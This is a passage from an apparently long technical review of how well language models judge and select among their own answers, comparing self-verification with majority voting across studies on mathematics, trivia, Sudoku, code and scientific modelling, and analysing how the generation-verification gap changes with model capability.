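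The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and verdicts became worth using only with more computation than that. The table gives computation as a multiple of the amount the vote needed to reach its best accuracy.

| Author and judge | Questions | To match the vote | Largest reported gain | Computation for that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
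| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | Not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The fine-tuned judges learned from verdicts that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions, so their results partly reflect outside help. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B judged without such training, and their gains are small. A gain of 1.7% on the 128 MATH problems is about two problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two. For all but the first two rows, Singhi and colleagues extended the vote's curve to the largest budgets as a flat line instead of measuring it there.

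The gains were larger on hard problems. The fine-tuned Llama judge's relative gain reached 30% on the hardest level of MATH, where right answers are probably outvoted most often.

Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for how a developer with enough computation to use verdicts should divide it between solutions and verdicts. With the Llama judge, the best number of solutions grew as total computation to the power 0.57, and the best number of verdicts per solution grew as total computation to the power 0.39. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

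Iyengar tested an adaptation of this rule on other models and judges. Like every other fixed rule in the comparison, it fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one setting. Estimating the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample and using them to plan came within 0.8 points of the best choice in each case. So the budget at which judging becomes worthwhile depends on the model, the judge and the questions, and a developer has to measure it.

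More elaborate checking has not clearly outperformed voting. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system in which one model rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps, and the model that wrote the answer judges each step. On 100 GPQA questions, the system accepted an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. It wrote about as many tokens as eight ordinary samples. A vote among eight samples, limited to the 35 questions with the most agreement, was right 82.9% of the time. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better. A vote among 30 samples, which used 1.57 times as many tokens as the checking system, answered 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy.

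### Checking an answer that the model could not find

These results support two different conclusions about self-judgment. The first is that if a gain disappears when the vote gets the same computation, the model has no advantage as a judge, since more attempts would have helped as much as its verdicts did. This is the right conclusion for a developer deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

Some evidence about judges' mistakes also fits the view that they solve the problem again. Lu and colleagues found that models judge more accurately on tasks they solve more accurately. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers from one another and from themselves. The judges accepted right answers more often on easy problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. A judge that solved each problem again would accept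 more right answers on easy problems, because it would reject a right answer whenever its own attempt failed. Zhou and colleagues examined the reasoning behind wrongful rejections to see how often the judge had made a solving mistake. But a judge that checks each step would also do worse on hard problems, where the steps are harder to follow.

The other conclusion is that judging means being able to check an answer once it is shown, however much compute that takes. A model might recognise a correct proof that it would almost never find itself, but need so many tokens to check it that voting would take less compute. Equal-compute comparisons test whether judging is a better use of compute than voting, so a model can do poorly on them and still be better at judging answers than at producing them.

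Results above the vote's plateau support this second view, because a judge that only solved the problem again would end up agreeing with a large vote. The untrained Llama and QwQ judges had the same token limits for verdicts as for solutions, so they could not make longer attempts when judging. But they beat the vote by a couple of problems at most, which is weak evidence.

On the AIME problem from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the self-judge gave a score of 0.98 to the only right solution among 200. If the judge had solved the problem again at its usual success rate, it would have agreed with that solution about once in 200 tries. It must have used the solution in front of it, or solved the problem far better under the judging prompt.

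*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers broader evidence from difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and human annotators decided which steps were right. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Approving every step would make the two shares equal, so on those problems the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones. However, rejecting every step of a mostly wrong solution would have the same effect.

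A direct test would give the judge right candidates for problems that the model rarely solves, and compare how often it accepts them with how often fresh attempts reach the right answer under the same token limit and frames. If the judge accepts right candidates far more often than fresh attempts succeed, that would be evidence of checking, provided that it also rejects most wrong candidates for the same problems. The test could then be repeated with only the final answers shown. If the judge's acceptance rates stay the same without the written reasoning, it is probably not checking the steps.

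For systems that can either pick an answer from a pool or write a new one, *ReSolve* (2026) separately counts the problems they solved when the pool held no right answer and the problems they failed when it held one. A system can solve the first kind only by writing a new answer.

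## Tasks where self-ranking helps and tasks where it barely beats chance

How much a model gains by ranking its own answers depends partly on whether it can check them in a way it did not while writing them. It can recompute a step of arithmetic or test a finished puzzle against the rules. But when the question asks for a name or a date, it can only try to recall the same fact again. Song and colleagues tested one model, Qwen-2 72B, on one task of each kind.

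| Task | Extra work open to the judge | Random draw | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | Recall the fact again | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K | Recompute a step | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku | Test rows, columns and blocks | 8.8% | 25.8% |

The filter closed about 0.5% of the gap to a perfect score on the trivia questions, 13% on GSM8K and 19% on Sudoku. The model reasoned before judging a Sudoku but gave one-word verdicts on the other two tasks. This difference probably matters little for GSM8K, where reasoned verdicts gave almost the same gain.

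### Recalling the same fact again

Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, and counted an answer as right if it matched any accepted answer. Qwen-2 7B got 29.1% right. Keeping the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" for each question raised accuracy by 0.79 points for the 7B model and 0.28 points for the 72B model. Using one probability cut-off for all questions lowered accuracy by 0.05 points for both. Among the 21 models tested, the largest gain was the 7B model's 0.79 points and the largest loss was 2.3 points.

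Song and colleagues suggest that a model can produce a fact only if it learned the fact in training, and that judging an answer draws on the same knowledge, so the model's verdict adds little. Kadavath and colleagues' filter did raise accuracy on trivia, but it could do so by dropping hard questions. Song and colleagues used only one-word verdicts for factual questions, so a model might do better if it reasoned about related facts first.

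### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

People often recognise a name they could not recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, to control how often a model saw each one. They wrote ten sentences per fact and used them to fine-tune eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

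After each pass through the sentences, the model had to supply the answer, judge the right answer and judge a wrong one. Verification accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

The models learned to judge the facts before they learned to produce them. At some stages, a model could verify answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. More training usually closed this gap, although Phi-4 Mini kept one throughout. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to judge them. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well.

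They then tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They made wrong versions by changing an index value by up to 2%, a score by up to ten points, or two of the five lottery numbers. The table gives averages over the three sets. The last column shows the accuracy of a hypothetical judge that is right whenever the model can produce the answer and otherwise flips a coin.

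| Model | Answers produced correctly | Verification accuracy | Recall plus coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Davidson and colleagues report the difference between the first two columns as the gap, which is 28 points for GPT 5.4. But a judge that only recalls and guesses would show nearly the same difference, so on average there is little sign that these models recognise facts they cannot produce.

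The averages may hide an effect on moderately familiar facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. Relying on the scores it could recall and guessing at random on the rest would give 75%.

Giving GPT 5.4 more room to reason did not help it produce more answers, and its verification accuracy rose only from 73% to 75%. It accepted more of the right answers (90% instead of 82%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (61% instead of 64%). This fits Song and colleagues' explanation, since more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

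Davidson and colleagues nevertheless revise that explanation, arguing that a factual gap exists while a model has seen a fact only a few times, and that Song and colleagues found none because their models had seen the facts often enough for both abilities to catch up. That can't be true of most of the questions, because even the 72B model got more than half of its answers wrong. The result could still come from a mixture of facts the models knew well and facts they hardly knew, but neither study measured how often the models had seen each fact.

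The experiments with invented facts show that a model can recognise a fact it almost never produces, which Song and colleagues' explanation doesn't allow for. But they don't overturn the finding that self-selection gains almost nothing, because the model's candidate pool will rarely contain such a fact. The wrong answers a model generates are also the ones it finds most plausible, so they may be harder to reject than a score that an experimenter has altered at random. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n. Their results are more useful to someone who already has two candidate answers and wants a model to choose between them.

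### Why a Sudoku can be hard to check

Song and colleagues tested models on 288 Sudoku puzzles, each with one solution. The solver must fill a 4-by-4 grid so that every row, column and 2-by-2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Among the models not fine-tuned as assistants, only three gained more than one percentage point from filtering. Qwen-2 72B gained 17.0 points, Llama 3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B went from 2.0% to 3.3%. Qwen-2 7B, which gained several points on GSM8K, gained nothing on Sudoku. Llama-2 70B got 0.86% of its grids right before filtering and none afterwards.

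In complexity theory, Sudoku is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. As the grid grows, the work of checking a solution grows slowly, while every known general method of finding one becomes impractical. But these growth rates don't determine whether a particular model can check a small grid without making a mistake.

To check a 4-by-4 grid, the model has to confirm that the original clues are still in place and then test 12 groups of four numbers. The digits of each column and block are spread over more than one line of text, so the model has to collect them correctly first. If it tests each group correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 12 right only 54% of the time. Even with Qwen-2 72B, about three quarters of the filtered grids were wrong.

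The worked example in Song and colleagues' judging prompt makes this kind of mistake. The first row of the proposed grid is 3, 4, 1, 2, but the example reads it as 4, 3, 1, 2 and so misses a changed clue. It still reaches the right verdict because of errors elsewhere in the grid. A model that imitated the example might check carelessly, so the prompt could account for some of the poor results.

Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku requires some reasoning and planning, which the smaller models lack. They also think the models probably saw many examples of checking mathematics in training but few of checking Sudoku. They describe this analysis as mostly post hoc and did not test it by training a model on Sudoku checks.

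### Mathematics, code, science and writing

Lu and colleagues compared nine tasks using newer models. Judging improved on the answering model's own accuracy more for Sudoku, GSM8K, AIME and 3SAT (a logic puzzle in which the solver must make a list of conditions true at once) than for GPQA, general-knowledge tests, common-sense questions and matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication requires calculation rather than recall, but Lu and colleagues point out that, unlike a Sudoku, it offers no shortcut for checking, so the judge has to redo the calculation.

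Whether self-ranking helps seems to depend less on the subject than on whether checking an answer takes less work than solving the problem. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, most of the benefit came when a different model did the judging. Gains from self-judgment were small on all nine tasks and no larger on tasks the models solved more accurately.

More elaborate judging can do better in mathematics. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, self-verification gained 15.5 points over a single answer on LiveBench Math, although a majority vote accounted for 7 of those points. In Liu's test, scoring each answer once gained Qwen3-235B only about 1.4 points on MATH-500.

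A model judging code can trace what a program would do without running it. In Singh and colleagues' test on software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored seven points higher than with its first patch when it chose among its own patches by comparing them in pairs, but only two points higher when it chose by scoring each one separately.

A model can also be better at judging code than at writing it. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) found that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked candidate database queries better than models with 13 billion parameters, but was poor at writing them. Across models, the two abilities usually go together. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found that models that solve more mathematics and coding problems are also better at finding errors in solutions. This doesn't guarantee that a better model gains more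 from selecting among its own outputs, because its errors are also harder to find.

The graduate-level science questions in GPQA require both recall and calculation. Selecting answers by Qwen3-235B's self-scores worked less well there than a majority vote, which fits the small gains Lu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. A model judging its own answer to a chemistry question can redo the calculation, but it can't check a compound's property that it has misremembered.

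The most favourable recent evidence for self-ranking in open-ended writing comes from *Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026). Each of its 866 questions sets a time and place between 1831 and 1930, and many ask for a passage or a line of dialogue that would fit. For each low-scoring answer, they asked the model that wrote it to choose between that answer and one from a genuine text of the period. The reasoning models chose the genuine text 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

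This is an easier test than choosing among a model's own samples. Underwood and colleagues found that nearly all the models wrote in a recognisably artificial style, and that their characters said "thee" and "thou" where period novels would not. A judge can use those signs to pick a real text over an imitation, but they don't help it choose between its own drafts if all the drafts share them.

### Choosing the best of four answers

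The best-known negative result on ranking one's own answers comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had each of 14 models write four answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The model then saw all four in one prompt, along with a few worked examples, and chose the best. Their measure compares the chosen answer with a random one from the same four:

$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

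S_disc is the average score of the chosen answers and S_gen that of the random ones. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the difference between them is a generation-verification gap in which the judge gives all the weight to one answer. The tasks were GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. MT-Bench is a set of varied instructions, and GPT-4 grades the responses out of 10.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
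| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | −5.9 | −1.6 | +0.9 | −0.17 |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 | Not tested |

Averaged over all the models, the differences were −0.76 percentage points on GSM8K, −0.99 on TriviaQA and +0.06 on TruthfulQA, and −0.06 points on MT-Bench. Only two of the more than 50 comparisons showed a significant gain, both on TriviaQA. LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1.

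Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing them. Their statistical test takes no advantage as its null hypothesis, so a non-significant result doesn't establish that the advantage is zero. Some of the losses also came from models that failed to name a choice. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, but 26% of its choices were invalid, and each of these received the score of the worst candidate. Without that model, the average advantage of choosing on TriviaQA would be slightly positive.

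They tried several other prompts. Tripling the number of worked examples raised LLaMA-2 7B Chat's result on GSM8K from −2.8 to +0.1 but lowered LLaMA-2 13B Chat's from −5.5 to −6.8. Adding reasoning to the examples made little difference on the other tasks, and scoring each answer separately gave similar results.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be the cause, because predicting the next token is more like writing than judging. They tested two models that had learned to fill in missing text instead. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Both gained only about one point on GSM8K. These models also differ from the others in their training data, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

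The Flan results are an exception to the pattern for factual recall. But a judge that sees four answers at once can gain by picking the most common one, without assessing any of them. Song and colleagues' judge saw one answer at a time, so it couldn't do this.

The reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' later test also gained almost nothing, but perhaps for a different reason, since they often check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

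### Small pools and similar candidates

A judge has less to choose from with four answers than with 200, and the strongest models had little room to improve. GPT-4-turbo was right on 93.6% of GSM8K answers, so a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points. But LLaMA-2 13B Chat had far more room to improve, since it was right only 28.3% of the time, and it still lost 5.5 points. A lack of right answers in the pool could have limited its gain but not caused a loss.

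The instruction to the judge may also have mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about nine points on GSM8K when Chen and colleagues asked it to choose the most consistent of eight answers. A later version gained only about one point when Jiang and colleagues asked it to choose the best of four. Having eight answers instead of four probably explains some of the difference, but the later version also seems to have made poor use of the agreement among its answers.

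Models find it harder to choose between similar candidates. In one of Jiang and colleagues' TruthfulQA examples, the question is what would happen to someone hit by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building. Two of the candidate answers are minor injuries, one is discomfort without injury, and the one marked correct is no injury. To test the effect of similarity, Jiang and colleagues made wrong answers less plausible by replacing those on TriviaQA with right answers to other questions and multiplying or dividing those on GSM8K by 100. The models then chose better on both tasks, and on TriviaQA they beat a random draw by a wide margin.

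Davidson and colleagues found a similar effect with the Billboard Hot 100 song chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. The difference faded as the time gap approached five weeks.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question on Natural Questions, so small pools can't explain the result. Pools whose answers were all right or all wrong might explain part of it, since filtering can't change accuracy on those. Some pools must have contained both right and wrong answers, though, because filtering lowered Llama-2 13B's accuracy by 2.3 points. Measuring coverage on the same questions would show how much a better judge could have improved accuracy.

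## How the gap changes as models become more capable

A more capable model is usually a better judge, but it also makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so the generation-verification gap can grow or shrink as models improve. Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that larger models gain more from judging, but their filter could also drop hard questions, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the gap grows.

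### The gap across model sizes

Song and colleagues looked for a trend with model size in their GSM8K results, which cover 128 answers per question from each of 21 base models (models not fine-tuned as assistants). The models came from six families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 family when the filter kept answers with a written score of at least 8.

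| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in points | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.64 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +2.78 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | +1.97 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | +2.08 | 14.3% |

The relative gap, which divides each question's gain by its distance from a perfect score, rises at every step, but the absolute gap is largest for the 1.5B model. Song and colleagues report the same contrast across model families. With written scores, the relative gap grows with pre-training compute (the amount of calculation in a model's initial training), while the absolute gap shows no clear trend. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between families.

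The evidence for a straight-line trend is weak. In Qwen-2, most of the rise came between the two smallest models. In Qwen-1.5, the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B before reaching 15.0% at 72B. Tournaments gave a much less regular pattern, with relative gaps of 10.3%, −4.6% and 32.1% for the 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen-1.5. Among models fine-tuned as assistants, the trend appeared in Llama-2-Chat, a family of only three models, but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct.

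Song and colleagues also say that the gap is zero or negative for nearly all judging methods in the smallest models. Their detailed results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, where six of eight settings gave no gain, but their other two examples, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a positive gap in seven of the eight. All three models gained less than one point from written scores and reasoned verdicts, however, so very small models seem to gain almost nothing from written judging.

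### How the relative gap can rise without better judgment

Part of the rise in the relative gap is arithmetic. Let p be single-sample accuracy, and suppose the judge accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones. For a single question, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{p\,(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

If t is larger than f and neither changes, this expression grows with p. The judge from the first example, which accepts three quarters of right answers and a third of wrong ones, gives these results for three authors of different ability:

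| Single-sample accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gap in points | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 11% |
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 50% |

The relative gap more than quadruples, although the judge separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row. The absolute gap rises and then falls, because there are few right answers to find when the generating model is weak and few wrong ones to remove when it is strong.

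The odds of a right answer are less sensitive to this effect, since filtering multiplies them by 2.25 in all three rows. For the Qwen-2 models, filtering multiplied the average odds by about 1.03, 1.12, 1.12 and 1.16, from smallest to largest. These factors are rough because they come from accuracies averaged over many questions. By this measure, the 72B model's verdicts on its own answers were only slightly more informative than the 1.5B model's. The 72B model may still have been a much better judge, if its mistakes were harder to catch.

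### Swapping authors and judges

Song and colleagues separated the two abilities by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, when the other model was held fixed. The gap was not always positive when a small model judged a larger one's answers.

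When a model judges itself, author and judge improve together, so the two effects oppose each other. That would explain why the absolute gap shows no steady trend with size. However, a stronger author can also shrink the gap by making fewer mistakes, as happens between the last two rows of the table above. Showing that the mistakes become harder to catch requires counting how many of them the judge rejects.

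### Why better models' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues made that count for their 15 models. They used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the stronger generators' errors did not come from a harder set of problems. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

If this judge accepted 90% of right answers from both authors, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was right by 2.8 for the weaker author and by 1.08 for the stronger one. Most judges in the study accepted the large majority of right answers, and somewhat more when the author was strong. Their acceptance was less useful for strong authors mainly because they accepted a larger share of those authors' wrong answers.

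Zhou and colleagues examined examples to find out why stronger models' errors are harder for a judge to catch. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which a judge can notice without following the mathematics. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that error to a wrong answer. The judge then has to notice the missing case, even though every later line looks sound. When another language model checked solutions for surface errors such as self-contradiction, it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

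Filtering helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems with GPT-4o as the judge, filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. With strong generators, replacing the small judge Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o added little, because both judges missed most of the mistakes.

A model can also find it harder to reject wrong answers when they are its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how often six models accepted their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts 40% of another model's errors would accept between 61% and 85% of comparable errors of its own.

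Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 21 post-trained models. The more accurate solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. Post-training for reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. In both families, it reduced the gain from self-verification and increased the gain from judging other families' answers.

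This appears to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap rises, but Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain and included reasoning models, which already check their work as they write. Song and colleagues tested only older base models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed models during training and also found that better generation did not bring a matching improvement in self-verification, even on the same task.

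Judging ability may also improve slowly among the most capable models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models trailed the leading commercial ones by at most about 10% in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. The prompt's wording could matter more than the choice of model. One prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3% by making it reject correct proofs. *Hard2Verify* also suggests that a judge may be able to find errors in the best models' answers without being as strong as those models.

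But balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and accepting wrong proofs does more harm in selection than rejecting right ones. A judge that accepts 95% of right proofs and 35% of wrong ones has the same balanced accuracy, 80%, as one that accepts 75% and 15%. Acceptance by the first judge multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 2.7, while acceptance by the second multiplies them by 5. The smaller open models shared the first judge's weakness, accepting flawed proofs considerably more often than the leading models did.

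### The Self-Verification Cliff

Jain's 2026 workshop paper, *The Self-Verification Cliff*, measured how many correct answers models miss when they select from their own outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash each answered 86 AIME problems eight times, then used their own judgment to choose one answer per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers, so they are simple to grade.

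GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems and selected a right one on 41.9%. In whole problems, that is 47 covered and 36 solved, leaving 11 on which the model had a right answer but chose a wrong one. Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the headroom. If b is the baseline, then

$$\frac{41.9 - b}{54.7 - b} = 0.36$$

which gives a baseline of about 35%, presumably the accuracy of a random draw. Self-selection therefore gained about 7 points, or six problems, and left 13 points unclaimed. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. A majority vote did not solve the problem for either model, because their answers varied so much.

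Jain concludes that the shortfall (coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers) grows as models become better at generating. The evidence is one comparison between two models from different companies, in which the stronger generator had the larger shortfall. One comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between the models, and neither model is its developer's most capable.

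The tests with outside judges are also small. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from the other family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. These differences are too small to show that an outside judge must be at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers.

Jain also calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement with a single model. But the share of headroom a model recovers depends on how it judges. In Zhao and colleagues' more compute-intensive procedure, with 200 answers per question, self-verification recovered 46% to 70% of the headroom over a single sample on the four main test sets.

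### What selection gains and what it leaves behind

Song and colleagues' rising relative gap and Jain's widening shortfall are compatible, because they measure different parts of the same headroom. If the baseline is a random draw,

$$\text{coverage} - \text{single-sample accuracy} = \text{gain} + \text{shortfall}$$

The gain is the selected answers' accuracy minus single-sample accuracy. When headroom grows, the gain and the shortfall can both grow, as in this invented example:

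| | Single sample | Selected | Coverage | Gain | Shortfall | Headroom recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 20% | 25% | 40% | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 35% | 47% | 65% | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The stronger model selects better, as measured by both the gain and the share recovered, but it leaves more right answers unused. A larger shortfall is not evidence of worse judgment, because if two models recovered the same share, the one with more headroom would still have the larger shortfall.

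The two studies also use different denominators. Jain divides the gain by the distance from the baseline to coverage, while Song and colleagues divide it by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. GPT-5.4-mini's gain of about 7 points is 36% of the first distance but about 11% of the second, which includes problems that none of the eight samples solved.

On any fixed set of questions, the gain and the shortfall both disappear as single-sample accuracy approaches 100%, because no headroom remains. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shows models close to that point on the entrance exam for American law schools. On one official test of 77 questions, the leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 92–97% of questions. Their few errors also appeared in all five samples, so there was no right answer to select. On a set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of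 GPT-5's answers. Small models gave consistent answers on only 35–45% of questions and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points from voting.

### Self-selection in newer models

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested self-selection in October 2026 with five inexpensive reasoning models. Each model wrote three answers per problem, read them together and picked one. The table shows the number of correct answers to 60 hard mathematics problems.

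| Model | One answer | Self-selected from three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 | 52 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31 | 30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 | 27 |

The strongest of the five models gained the most, but the others follow no steady pattern, and DeepSeek's gain is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Qwen3-Next had a right answer in its pool for 38 problems but chose one for only 30. Together the models went from 173 right answers to 185. A majority vote on the same pools, which needs no judge, got 182 and so achieved most of the improvement.

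On programming problems, the five models solved 419 of 500 cases with one answer but only 376 after choosing among three of their own answers. Many of the losses came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues submitted the first non-empty program in those cases, the total rose to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples supplied with each problem solved 453 of the 457 cases in which at least one candidate was correct.

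They also had a more expensive model, Claude Opus 5.5, answer each problem once. It solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems, so even a perfect judge could have added only three.

Evidence from scientific modelling suggests that the gap can shrink in stronger models. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model uses Python to try out formulas on real data, then submits one. A formula scores 0.5 if it predicts unseen data as well as the best published law, and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. The best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was 0.03 to 0.04. Some weaker models found formulas about as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones.

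This is a looser test of self-judgment than choosing among finished answers. The models could calculate how well each formula fitted the data they had, so they did not have to rely on their own judgment alone. Which formula turns out best is also partly due to luck, particularly when a model tries many. The comparison covers only predictive fit, and there may have been good scientific reasons to reject the formula with the highest score.

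A second experiment in the same study is closer to best-of-n. GPT-5.4-mini made several independent attempts at each of 118 problems and then chose among its final formulas. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 would have gained a perfect selector 4.5 points in predictive fit or 5.3 points in scientific validity, but the model's own choices improved by less than 2 points on either measure. In groups of five, 60% of its choices were worse than another candidate on at least one measure and no better on the other, so a trade-off between fit and validity cannot explain them. This result agrees with Jain's for the same model.

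Some of the gains reported for recent agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, come from using a separate model as the judge. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each step of a command-line task and another choose which to carry out. This raised accuracy by 5–10%. But the models that proposed actions solved about 47% and 73% of the tasks by themselves, while those that chose solved 82% and 88%, so the gain may come from the choosing model's greater ability to solve the tasks.

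A separate judge does not always recover much more. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among three repairs for each of 500 software issues, written by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models solved 76.1% of the issues on average, the selected repairs solved 78.2%, and at least one of the three repairs was correct for 84.4% (the coverage). The judge recovered about a quarter of the gap between a random pick and coverage, and the repairs it selected solved seven more issues than the best single model.

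## Fine-tuning on self-selected answers

Selecting among a model's answers takes extra computation every time someone asks a question. A developer can instead do the sampling and judging once, over a large set of questions, and train the model on the selected answers. If the training works, a single answer from the trained model is as accurate as a selected answer from the original.

### From verdicts to training data

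After the sampling and judging, the developer keeps the accepted answers, or pairs each accepted answer with a rejected one, and fine-tunes the model on this data. With accepted answers alone, fine-tuning maximises their total log-probability under the new model f:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{accepted}} \log f(y \mid x)$$

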